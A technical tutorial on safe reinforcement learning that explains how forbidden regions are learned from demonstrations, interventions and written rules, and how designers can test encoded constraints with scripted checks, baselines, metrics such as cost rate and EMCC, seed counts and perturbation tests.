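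## Learning a region that nobody has drawn

In the cases so far, someone could write down where the region is. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025) gives an example where this is hard, an off-road vehicle that must avoid terrain that would flip it. Few people could write that rule as a function of slope, speed and soil, but a good driver follows it. A designer can try to learn such a region from people who avoid it, from people who stop the agent, or from a description in words.

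### The specification objection

The earlier objection that constraints only move the specification problem from the reward function to the cost function also stems from the difficulty of writing a region down. Ray and colleagues replied in part by conjecturing that prohibitions transfer between tasks better than goals do. They also conjectured that separating "dos" from "don'ts" makes the don'ts easier to learn, because an algorithm that builds in some of a problem's structure has fewer solutions to search through. They tested neither conjecture.

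*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) argues that a language model can finish learning prohibitions because they are discrete and finite, whereas human preferences are inexhaustible. As evidence, it cites the success of training on negative examples alone. The argument may hold for rules against particular acts, but a forbidden region on a floor isn't a finite list. Its edge can be anywhere, and an expert who stays well clear of it reveals little about where it is.

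### Inferring a region from a detour

Inverse constrained reinforcement learning infers a region from the behavior of an expert who respects it. For example, suppose an agent moves on a grid with three rows and four columns. It starts in the top left corner, the goal is in the bottom left corner, and each step gives a reward of −1. The cells of the middle row are A, B, C and D, from left to right. Crossing at A takes 2 steps, at B 4, at C 6 and at D 8. The expert always crosses at C.

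1. Train an agent on the reward alone. It crosses at A.
2. Compare it with the expert, who never enters A even though this would save 4 steps. Mark A as costly.
3. Retrain the agent. It now crosses at B. The expert has entered every other cell on this route, so B must be the problem. Mark B.
4. Retrain again. The agent crosses at C, like the expert, and the procedure stops.

Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn this into a calculation. They assume that the expert usually takes good routes but sometimes worse ones. If $R(\xi)$ is the return of route $\xi$ and $C$ is the set of forbidden cells, each permitted route has the probability

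$$P(\xi) = \frac{e^{R(\xi)}}{Z(C)},$$

where $Z(C)$ is the sum of $e^{R}$ over all permitted routes. The best explanation forbids the routes that the expert would otherwise have been most likely to take, without forbidding any route the expert did take. Counting only the four routes above:

| Forbidden cells | Probability that the expert crosses at C |
|---|---|
| None | 1.6% |
| D | 1.6% |
| A | 11.7% |
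| A and B | 88% |
| A, B and D | 100% |

The algorithm adds one constraint at a time, choosing the one that removes the most probability, and stops when the next one would barely improve the match with the demonstrations.

On large or continuous maps, a neural network replaces the list of cells. It estimates the probability $\phi(s,a)$ that action $a$ is permitted in state $s$, and the cost can be $-\log\phi$. Training raises $\phi$ where the expert goes and lowers it where the agent goes. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024) note in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that states visited by both receive conflicting updates, which slows training and can lead the network to mark safe states as forbidden.

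### Cells the expert had no reason to visit

The demonstrations don't show whether D is forbidden, because an expert in a hurry would cross at C either way. Scobee and Sastry's algorithm stops when the match to the demonstrations improves by at most 0.1, measured as a fall in KL divergence. If every demonstration crosses at C, forbidding D improves the match by 0.127, so the algorithm would mark D as forbidden too.

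More demonstrations help only if the expert sometimes takes lower-reward routes. Under the formula above, an expert who is allowed to cross at D does so on 12% of trips, so the probability that it never crosses there in 20 trips is only 8%. If the expert is twice as sensitive to reward, that probability rises to 70%. A better expert's avoidance of a place is therefore weaker evidence that the place is forbidden.

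Scobee and Sastry's algorithm missed some constraints and inferred others that didn't exist. On a 9-by-9 grid with 100 simulated demonstrations, it missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left, a move that an agent heading for the bottom right corner wouldn't make anyway. With fewer demonstrations, it wrongly marked more things as forbidden. They also recorded 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle on the floor. The algorithm found the obstacle, but left some of its cells unmarked and marked three cells outside it.

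Searching for the smallest region causes a related error. On the earlier two-route grid, the shortcut crosses two hazard cells in a row. Forbidding either cell is enough to explain the detour, so the algorithm marks only one. An agent that starts elsewhere could then drive through the unmarked cell.

The expert's reward can also be ambiguous. A coin at C worth more than 4 would explain the expert's route without any forbidden cells. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that methods generally avoid this problem by assuming the reward is known. *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (2023) drops that assumption. If two demonstrated policies each stay within a budget on expected cost, so does any policy that follows one in some episodes and the other in the rest, and the method relies on this. It guarantees safety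 for mixtures of the demonstrated policies, but it does not locate the region.

Demonstrations of several tasks can reveal constraints that demonstrations of one task leave ambiguous. In *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, Kim, Swamy and colleagues learn constraints that hold across tasks, such as a kitchen robot's rule against breaking plates. On the grid, the designer could ask the expert to go from the top right corner to the bottom right corner. Crossing at D takes 2 steps and crossing at C takes 4, so the expert's choice shows whether D is allowed.

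### Whether learned prohibitions transfer

Liu and colleagues give an example that supports Ray and colleagues' conjecture about transfer. A shortcut through a forbidden state earns 10 and a detour earns 9, and the expert takes the detour. A learner could explain the expert's choice with a ban on the state or with a penalty of, say, 1.5 for entering it. In a new environment, the detour earns only 8. The shortcut still earns 8.5 after the penalty, so an agent that learned the penalty enters the forbidden state, while an agent that learned the ban takes the detour.

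Inferring a penalty is simpler, however, because training then needs no separate constraint. *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Yue et al., 2025) describes this as a trade-off between simpler inference and better generalization to new environments.

A learned constraint may not transfer to a different robot. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* shows that learning constraints from demonstrations recovers all the states from which failure is inevitable, not just those where it has already happened. Which states these are depends on how the demonstrator moves. An expert that drives at 2 m/s and can brake at 1 m/s² needs 2 m to stop, so at that speed it never comes within 2 m of a keep-out zone straight ahead, and the learned region includes those 2 m. This is useful for the same robot because the region already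 accounts for its braking distance. At the same speed, a robot with half the braking power needs 4 m and would start to brake too late. One with four times the braking power needs only 0.5 m and would avoid space it could safely use.

*Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020) tested whether constraints learned from a simulated four-legged robot transfer to a point robot and to the same four-legged robot with two legs disabled. Two comparison methods kept the cost at zero but earned less reward than an agent trained without constraints. Zero cost after transfer can therefore mean that the learned constraint region is far too large.

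### Learning only from safe demonstrations

A practical drawback of the grid procedure is that, in each round, the agent drives through cells that nobody has marked yet. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) avoids this by trying the shortcuts in a learned model.

Their method, CF-KKT, first uses the expert's data to learn a model of how actions change the state. It then takes short stretches of the expert's path, varies the actions at random, and predicts where the agent would have gone and how much reward it would have earned. If a varied path earns more reward than the expert's, at least one state on it must be forbidden. Zhang and colleagues prove this assuming that the expert acts optimally and the model has no errors. But the method raises the estimated cost along the whole varied path, so it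 can also mark safe states as forbidden.

An experiment in four simple mazes compared CF-KKT with ICSDICE, an earlier method that also received data with possible violations. The score was the area shared by the true and predicted regions, divided by the area covered by either. CF-KKT averaged 0.707 and ICSDICE 0.425. For every method, the predicted region was the 15% of the map with the highest estimated cost, so the score measures how well a method finds the region's location and shape, not its size.

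Zhang and colleagues then planned routes around the learned regions. On average across the mazes, the agent spent 18% of its steps in the true forbidden region with ICSDICE's map and 7.5% with CF-KKT's. With the true map it still spent almost 3% there, because its controller cut across corners.

CF-KKT reduced violations by 35% to 97% compared with ICSDICE on five simulated robots. For a four-legged robot with a forbidden area behind it, violations fell from 82 to 15 per 1,000 steps, and the reward rose slightly.

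A simpler test shows how an imperfect expert affects the result. The learner was told that the boundary was a straight line and only had to find its position, which was −3 for the same robot. From one demonstration, Zhang and colleagues' method for known shapes put it at −2.05, which forbids almost one unit of safe ground. They link this error to a demonstration that was further from optimal. ICSDICE put the boundary at −3.99. Unlike the first error, this one is dangerous because it would let the robot go almost one unit too far.

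CF-KKT needs a known reward that changes smoothly and a learned model that is accurate away from the demonstrations. Zhang and colleagues also had to tune the method separately for each environment.

### Human demonstrations in Safety-Gymnasium

*Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2026) presents SafeQIL, which estimates the probability $p$ that a state comes from the demonstrations. Where $p$ is low, the agent receives mostly $\log p$ instead of the task reward. A familiar state with $p = 0.9$ has a penalty of about 0.1, and an unfamiliar one with $p = 0.01$ has a penalty of 4.6. SafeQIL treats unfamiliar states as unsafe without trying to recover the region, so an agent on the grid would avoid D.

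They recorded 40 keyboard-controlled demonstrations for each of four tasks and trained every method with three seeds. SAC ignores safety, and VICRL is an earlier inverse method. Each entry gives reward, then cost:

| Task | SAC | SafeQIL | VICRL | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 27.5, 49 | 5.3, 34 | 21.9, 63 | 11.4, 0 |
| Circle | 58.8, 392 | 27.1, 29 | 26.3, 5 | 24.3, 0 |
| Button | 19.5, 299 | −3.8, 70 | −14.1, 35 | 14.1, 0 |
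| Push | 1.5, 245 | −0.6, 57 | −9.1, 56 | 7.5, 0 |

The human driver earned a positive reward at zero cost on every task, and no learned policy came close on Goal, Button or Push. VICRL had a higher cost than SAC on Goal, which surprised Papadopoulos and Vouros. But VICRL builds on PPO, which had a cost of 57 to 61 without any constraint, so VICRL seems to have learned almost nothing about the hazards, rather than to have raised the cost.

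VICRL did best on Circle, probably because the boundary there stays in the same place. On Goal, the hazards move every episode, so a method has to learn how hazards appear in the sensor readings. The conjecture that prohibitions are easy to learn therefore has some support for fixed regions but little for randomized layouts.

### Learning from people who stop the agent

Someone who can't demonstrate a task may still recognize when it is going wrong. Tennenholtz, Merlis and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Terminator*, learn a cost from the moments when a supervisor ends the episode. Unlike a designed termination rule, the supervisor's reasons are unknown to the agent. They assume that discomfort accumulates, so that the probability of a stop at step $h$ is

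$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(c_1 + \dots + c_h - b)}},$$

where $c_t$ is the unknown cost of step $t$ and $b$ measures the supervisor's patience. With $b = 6$ and a cost of 1 per mistake, the probability is 0.2% per step before any mistake, 5% after three and 50% after six. The step at which the person intervenes may itself be harmless, so the method spreads the blame over recent steps. It also learns from every step without a stop.

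The test used a driving game with a five-lane road. Five people were asked to stop recorded drives that caused "continual discomfort". A model trained on 512 stops then took over the supervisors' role while the agent trained. An agent that ignored the stops earned a reward of 4.9, and one with a fixed penalty for each stop earned 7.4. The new method earned 8.3, or 11.8 when it also subtracted the estimated cost from the reward.

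These figures measure how much reward the agent earned before being stopped, not passenger comfort. An agent could also do well by avoiding the behavior that the model of the supervisors detects, even if real passengers would object to something else.

### Regions described in words

A user might prefer simply to tell the robot what to avoid. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Natural Language Constraints*, introduced HazardWorld, where each episode comes with a written rule. They collected 984 rules for a grid with lava, water and grass, and 2,381 for a robot in Safety Gym. The rules come in three types:

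- A budgetary rule allows a number of entries, such as walking on lava up to five times.
- A relational rule sets a distance, such as staying more than two steps from water. Measured in grid moves, this turns one water cell into 13 forbidden cells.
- A sequential rule depends on the past, such as not walking on water after walking on grass. The agent needs memory to follow it.

In the grid version, one network takes the rule and the agent's surroundings as input and predicts which visible cells are forbidden and how many times the rule allows the agent to enter them. A second network chooses the actions. Because the networks are separate, the designer can retrain the second for a new task without retraining the first.

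Yang and colleagues tested this with new layouts, unseen wordings and a changed reward, in which a key previously worth 3 was worth −3. The agent generally earned more and broke fewer rules than one that processed text and surroundings together. This is fairly direct evidence that a learned prohibition can still work when the task changes. However, the kinds of rule were the same as in training, and the first network had learned from the simulator's true labels, so someone had still defined the regions.

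*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Free-form Natural Language Constraints and Pre-Trained Language Models* (2024) removes the need for those labels during policy training. Pretrained language models compare the rule with a text description of what the agent observes and predict the cost. They sometimes classify a risky but permitted action as a violation, which makes the agent more cautious than the rule requires.

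### Using a learned region

A designer can use a learned region as the cost in Lagrangian training, but should enlarge it first. The overlap score doesn't determine how much to enlarge it. Suppose a hazard has a radius of 30 cm and the learned region has an overlap score of 0.707. The learned disc falls 5 cm short all round if it has the right center but is too small, and 8 cm short on one side if it has the right size but is off-center. The margin has to cover the largest gap, which the designer can measure only where the true region is known or a person has labeled some points near the edge.

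Training several networks on different samples of the demonstrations shows where the region is uncertain. If the networks disagree about a cell, the demonstrations probably don't show whether it is in the region. Tennenholtz and colleagues use the lowest cost that any of their three networks predicts, because this encourages exploration. If entering the region even once does serious damage, using the highest prediction is safer.

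If the designer forbids every doubtful cell, the agent never enters D and can't discover that D was safe. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) compares a built-in prohibition with a learned rule in a simple model. If people never reward the act, the probability that the agent violates the learned rule after $n$ experiences is $\alpha/(\alpha + \beta + n)$, where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ describe the agent's initial disposition. If both are 1, the probability falls to 1% after 98 experiences but never reaches zero. The agent never violates the built-in prohibition, but experience can't correct it either. In a simulator, where entry does no harm, it makes sense to let the agent try doubtful cells and record whether they violate the constraint. On a real machine, the designer should keep them forbidden until someone has demonstrated that they are safe.

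The designer should also test the learned region on a task it wasn't learned from. An agent that has learned to avoid A and B will pass tests on the original task whether or not D is dangerous. Moving the start and goal to the right-hand side sends the agent through D, where the simulator's true cost shows whether the learned region missed a hazard.

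## Checking that the encoded region does its job

A low cost can mean that the agent avoids the region, that the simulator never registers the region, or that the agent hardly moves. Checking the environment before training rules out many of the explanations other than avoidance.

### Driving through the region with a script

A script can move the robot along a known path and compare the reported cost with the geometry. If a straight path passes a round hazard's center at a distance $b$, and the robot moves $v$ meters per step, it spends about

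$$N = \frac{2\sqrt{r^2 - b^2}}{v}$$

steps inside a hazard of radius $r$. With an indicator cost and a radius of 0.3 m, the script should report the following totals, give or take one step:

| Path | Speed | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Through the center | 2 cm per step | 30 |
| 29 cm from the center | 2 cm per step | 8 |
| 31 cm from the center | 2 cm per step | 0 |
| Full circle, 35 cm from the center | 2 cm per step | 0 |
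| Through the center | 20 cm per step | 3 |

If the central crossing gives a cost of 40, the simulator is using a radius of 0.4 m, perhaps because someone accidentally added the robot's radius. If it gives 0, the cost for that object is probably switched off. The test has to compute the geometry independently, because calling the environment's distance function would repeat any mistake in it.

The script should repeat these paths with every body that could cause or suffer harm, such as a pushed block or each link of an arm. It should also test contact with objects that are meant to carry no cost. At level 1 of Safety-Gymnasium's Goal task, for example, hitting the vase should add no cost. A designer who copies that level but wants to protect the vase will learn from this test that the constraint doesn't cover it.

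Placing the agent at random positions tests the rest of the floor. Eight hazards of radius 0.3 m cover about 14% of a 4 m by 4 m floor, as in the earlier example, so about 14% of random positions should have a cost. A share near 25% would again suggest a radius of 0.4 m. Plotting the positions where the cost doesn't match the geometry usually makes the cause obvious.

Driving the robot by hand is also worthwhile. If a person or script reaches the goal without entering the region, a safe route exists, and the return from that run is a useful reference. Safety-Gymnasium has keyboard-controlled "Debug" versions of its environments for some of its robots. On the HASARD tasks, an expert human still outperforms every training method, so low scores there are at least partly a failure of learning.

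### Training without the constraint

The next step is to train an agent that ignores cost. If it stays within the budget anyway, the constraint isn't binding and a constrained agent's low cost proves little. Ray and colleagues trained unconstrained agents in Safety Gym partly to show that their tasks weren't trivially safe.

CRAX's Height and Pathway tasks fail this check at level 1, where PPO's costs of 20.2 and 15.0 are already within the budget of 25. PPO first exceeds the budget at level 2 on Height, with a cost of 52.1, and at level 3 on Pathway. A budget of 10 on Pathway would have been below PPO's cost at every level.

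The result also depends on the training method. Tomilin and colleagues found that SAC trained without a constraint exceeded the budget on Height at level 1, where PPO had stayed within it. A designer should therefore try at least two unconstrained methods before concluding that a region is irrelevant.

If the unconstrained agent earns little reward, its low cost isn't evidence about the region, because the agent may not have learned to move. Safety Gym's nine unconstrained environments help find such problems. If an agent fails there, the problem is in the task, the robot or the training settings, and changing the region won't help.

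A designer who rebuilds an existing environment can also compare the new version's learning curves with the original's. Tomilin and colleagues did this for a task in which a four-legged robot must obey a speed limit, using PPO-Lagrangian and ten seeds in both CRAX and Safety-Gymnasium. The final behavior matched well, with both versions reaching a reward of about 3,000 and the cost hovering around 25. The learning speed differed, as CRAX reached this level after about 1 million steps and Safety-Gymnasium after 1.9 million.

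### Six measures on one small log

Once a constrained agent is training, which run looks safer can depend on the measure used. Suppose two runs each last five episodes of 100 steps, with a budget of 10 per episode. A streak is a series of consecutive steps that all have violations.

| Episode | Run A: return | Run A: cost | Run A: longest streak | Run B: return | Run B: cost | Run B: longest streak |
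|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 14 | 3 | 3 | 40 | 40 |
| 2 | 5 | 12 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| 3 | 8 | 8 | 2 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 10 | 8 | 2 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 12 | 8 | 2 | 9 | 0 | 0 |

Both runs have an average cost of 10, but they differ on almost everything else:

| Measure | Calculation | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final return | Return of the last episode | 12 | 9 |
| Final episode cost | Cost of the last episode | 8 | 0 |
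| Episodes with any violation | Share of episodes with a cost above 0 | 100% | 40% |
| Cost rate | Total cost divided by total steps | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Cumulative excess | Average amount over budget, divided by the budget | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| EMCC | Average of longest streak divided by episode length | 0.024 | 0.09 |

Ray and colleagues recommend the cost rate for judging safety during training, because a lower rate means that fewer unsafe events occurred. The average training episode stayed within budget if the cost rate times the episode length is at most $d$. Both runs pass this test, since $0.1 \times 100 = 10$, although both began over budget. Ray and colleagues acknowledge that a run with large swings in cost can have the same cost rate as a steady one.

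Under their rule for comparing runs, A beats B because both end within the budget with equal cost rates and A has the higher return. B ends with no violations, but the rule doesn't count this in its favor. That makes sense if a cost of 10 is acceptable, but not if the region is something like a cliff edge, where even one violation is too many.

Cumulative excess, which Tomilin and colleagues use, counts only the cost above the budget:

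$$\text{CumViol} = \frac{1}{d\,(T_1 - T_0)} \int_{T_0}^{T_1} \max\big(\hat C(t) - d,\, 0\big)\, dt,$$

where $\hat C(t)$ is the average episode cost after $t$ training steps, and training runs from $T_0$ to $T_1$. It exposes problems that final scores miss. On CRAX's Humanoid Velocity task, four constrained methods all ended within the budget, but three of them had exceeded it during training. P3O's average excess was larger than the entire budget.

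Both measures can fall just because a run is longer. If run B continued for another five clean episodes, its cost rate would fall to 0.05 and its cumulative excess to 0.30, although its first episode would be just as bad. Comparisons should therefore use runs of equal length.

### When EMCC and the cost rate disagree

EMCC, or expected maximum consecutive cost steps, comes from Eckel and colleagues, who wanted to distinguish one long stay in a region from many brief entries. They calculate it as follows:

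1. Choose a part of training, such as the first third.
2. For each episode, divide the longest streak of violations by the episode's length.
3. For each rollout, meaning the episodes collected between two updates, keep the largest result.
4. Average these values over the rollouts, or over only the worst of them, such as the worst 10%.

In the example above, each rollout is a single episode and the average covers them all.

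At level 3 of Circle2D, CPO and WCSAC both had a cost rate of 0.11. In the last third of training, however, CPO's EMCC was 0.20 and WCSAC's was 0.50, meaning that WCSAC's worst training episodes included much longer stays in the region. WCSAC's final policy was still safer, with a cost of almost zero, while CPO's final policy had a cost of 8.3, above the limit of 5.

On Safety-Gymnasium's Circle task, TRPO-Lag had a lower cost rate than SAC-Lag (0.17 against 0.33) but a higher EMCC in the last third of training (0.58 against 0.21). Eckel and colleagues take this as a sign that TRPO-Lag explored more dangerously. The comparison isn't quite fair, because EMCC counts only the worst episode of each rollout, and TRPO-Lag's rollouts contained 20 episodes while SAC-Lag's contained one.

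Suppose an agent's longest streak takes up half of the episode in one episode out of 20, and a tenth of it in the others. With one episode per rollout, the worst 10% of rollouts average 0.30. With 20 per rollout, 64% of rollouts contain at least one long-streak episode, so the worst 10% average 0.50. The same behavior therefore scores higher when each rollout has more episodes. Using the same number of episodes per rollout for every method would remove this bias. In the Circle2D comparison, the bias is against CPO instead, which had ten episodes per rollout and still scored lower, so that result is more convincing.

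An agent that ignores the region can also have a low EMCC. TRPO-Lag drove straight through the circle at level 2 of Circle2D, yet its EMCC was 0.18, the lowest of the five methods, because crossing took only nine of 50 steps. Its episode cost of 9 showed the problem. Eckel and colleagues advise reading EMCC and episode cost together, because a low, steady EMCC with a cost that stays above the limit suggests that the agent has stopped exploring.

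EMCC helps when episodes can end early. On a task with a hopping robot, TRPO-Lag had a lower episode cost than SAC-LB early in training, largely because its episodes were much shorter. But its longest streaks of unsafe steps were longer relative to episode length (0.85 against 0.76). All of these results come from three seeds, so they show that the measures can rank methods differently, but they don't establish which method explores more safely.

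### How many runs and test episodes

Tomilin and colleagues ran every CRAX baseline with 20 seeds at level 1. The 95% confidence interval was about ±90% of the mean with two seeds, and narrowed to the ±40% and ±22% given earlier with three and five. Part of this narrowing comes from how the interval is calculated. For the same spread between runs, a standard t-interval extends 2.5 standard deviations either side of the mean with three runs, 1.2 with five and 0.7 with ten.

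Three seeds gave a misleadingly narrow interval on two tasks, Reach and Push. With ten seeds, the interval was about 5% on the easiest tasks but still about 30% on the hardest, where some runs never learned a useful policy. In such cases, the number of failed runs is more informative than the average.

Policies with similar returns can differ in safety. In *Benchmarking Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning in Aquatic Navigation* (2021), models from two seeds had similar returns, but those from one seed violated a safety property by about 9.3% and those from the other by 0%. Choosing the seed with the best return could therefore yield an unsafe policy.

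Five seeds seem a reasonable minimum for comparing averages, and ten are better for tasks where training sometimes fails. Ten are still few for a yes-or-no question, such as whether a run stays within the budget. If all ten runs do, up to 26% of seeds could still fail, at 95% confidence.

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* advises keeping training curves separate from final test results. The episodes used to choose a saved version of a policy should also be separate from those used in the final test. A policy that violates the constraint in 10% of episodes has a 35% chance of showing no violations over ten episodes. Among ten such policies, at least one will almost certainly show none. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) avoids this problem by using ten episodes to select one version per seed, then testing that version on 1,000 more. It counts an episode as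 safe only if every state meets every constraint, and also reports the largest violation.

The number of test episodes limits what a clean record can prove:

| Test episodes without a violation | Highest plausible violation rate, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 128 | 2.3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

### Changing one thing at a time

Low cost on familiar layouts doesn't show what the agent learned. To find out, the designer can freeze the policy and run it on the same layouts with and without a change to one feature of the environment.

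**Moving the region** shows whether the agent has learned to avoid it. An agent that has will take a new route, while one that has memorized a path will go around the old position and enter the new one. HASARD's heatmaps make this easy to see by overlaying the agent's recent locations on the map. In Circle2D, a designer can get a similar effect by moving the point of highest reward (`optima_perturbation`).

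**Resizing the region** tests whether the agent responds to its size. If a hazard's radius grows from 0.3 m to 0.5 m, the agent should pass 0.2 m farther from the hazard's center. If the agent's path doesn't change, it probably senses only the center, as with pseudo-lidar. In Circle2D, `constraint_radius` sets the region's radius.

To test whether the agent uses its hazard readings, the designer can set them to the value for "nothing nearby" while leaving the cost signal on. If the cost hardly changes, the agent wasn't using the readings. An agent that does use them should also steer around a patch of clear floor when given a false hazard reading there.

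An agent that still drives to the goal's usual location after **the goal is removed** has learned the location rather than how to find the goal. Recording the constraint cost in this test is also useful, because an agent whose normal routes rarely cross hazards may enter them once it starts to wander.

**Remove the filter.** A rise in violations means that the agent depends on the filter, even if it still completes the task.

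Ray and colleagues proposed, but did not run, two related tests in which the agent continues to learn. One keeps the task and changes the safety requirements, for example by moving an agent from level 1 to level 2, and measures how quickly the agent adapts. The other keeps the safety requirements and changes the task, to check whether the agent forgets the requirements while learning the new task.

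Published perturbation tests mostly add obstacles. In *Constrained Differentiable Policy Learning for Safe Quadrotor Navigation*, Tan, Krishnapur and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated drone to avoid cylinders and found that it coped with denser layouts than those in training. It probably helped that the policy receives each obstacle's position, radius and clearance, processes every obstacle with the same small network, and combines the results in a way that works for any number of obstacles in any order.

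### From the simulator to a real robot

Testing a policy in a second simulator is an easy intermediate step that shows whether the policy depends on the first simulator's physics. Tan and colleagues report that their drone policy transferred without retraining to both a second simulator and a physical drone.

On the physical drone, the policy received the obstacles' positions and sizes directly, and the physical objects only stood in for the virtual cylinders. The flights therefore tested whether the drone's motion transferred from simulation, but not whether it could recognize a forbidden region.

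He, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation*, trained a policy for a wheeled robot with a CVaR limit on cost, then calculated every action the policy might take if its observations were slightly wrong. Their safety rate is the share of tested states in which all those actions stay within set margins. In simulation, the policy succeeded in 98.3% of episodes and had a safety rate of 99.1%. They also report that the policy transferred successfully to a physical robot.

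A method can have a high safety rate and still collide often. In the same simulated tests, an unconstrained method had a safety rate of 98.4% but collided in 15% of episodes, while another method had a lower safety rate, 97.4%, and collided in only 4%. The safety rate averages over many states, and a few bad ones are enough to cause a collision. He and colleagues also found that the method with the lowest average cost didn't have the highest safety rate. Designers should therefore report collisions on the real robot separately from calculated measures like these.

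### Tracing a failure to the encoding

Many failures point to a specific mistake in how the designer encoded the region, the goal or the sensors.

| Sign of failure | Likely encoding error |
|---|---|
| A scripted robot stands in the region at no cost | The cost is switched off, or the check covers a different body |
| A scripted crossing costs more steps than the geometry predicts | The region's radius is too large, often because the robot's radius is counted twice |
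| Slow crossings have a cost but some fast ones don't | The simulator checks only the position at the end of each step |
| An unconstrained agent stays within the budget | The best route avoids the region, or the budget is too loose |
| The agent enters the region early and ends the episode | Termination costs less than the step penalties it avoids |
| The agent stops at the near edge, facing the goal | The progress reward uses straight-line distance |
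| The agent keeps clipping the edges of hazards | A depth cost makes shallow entries cheap |
| Moving the region raises the cost, but hiding it doesn't | The training layout never changed, or the sensors don't detect the region |
| The agent enters larger hazards but avoids small ones | The observation leaves out the region's size |
| The agent goes to the same place when the goal is gone | The goal's position hardly varied in training |
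| Violations rise when the filter is removed | Training had no penalty for interventions |
| A pushed object passes through the region at no cost | The cost function checks only the agent |
| Small incursions appear in a second simulator or on a robot | The region has too little margin for braking, delay or position error |
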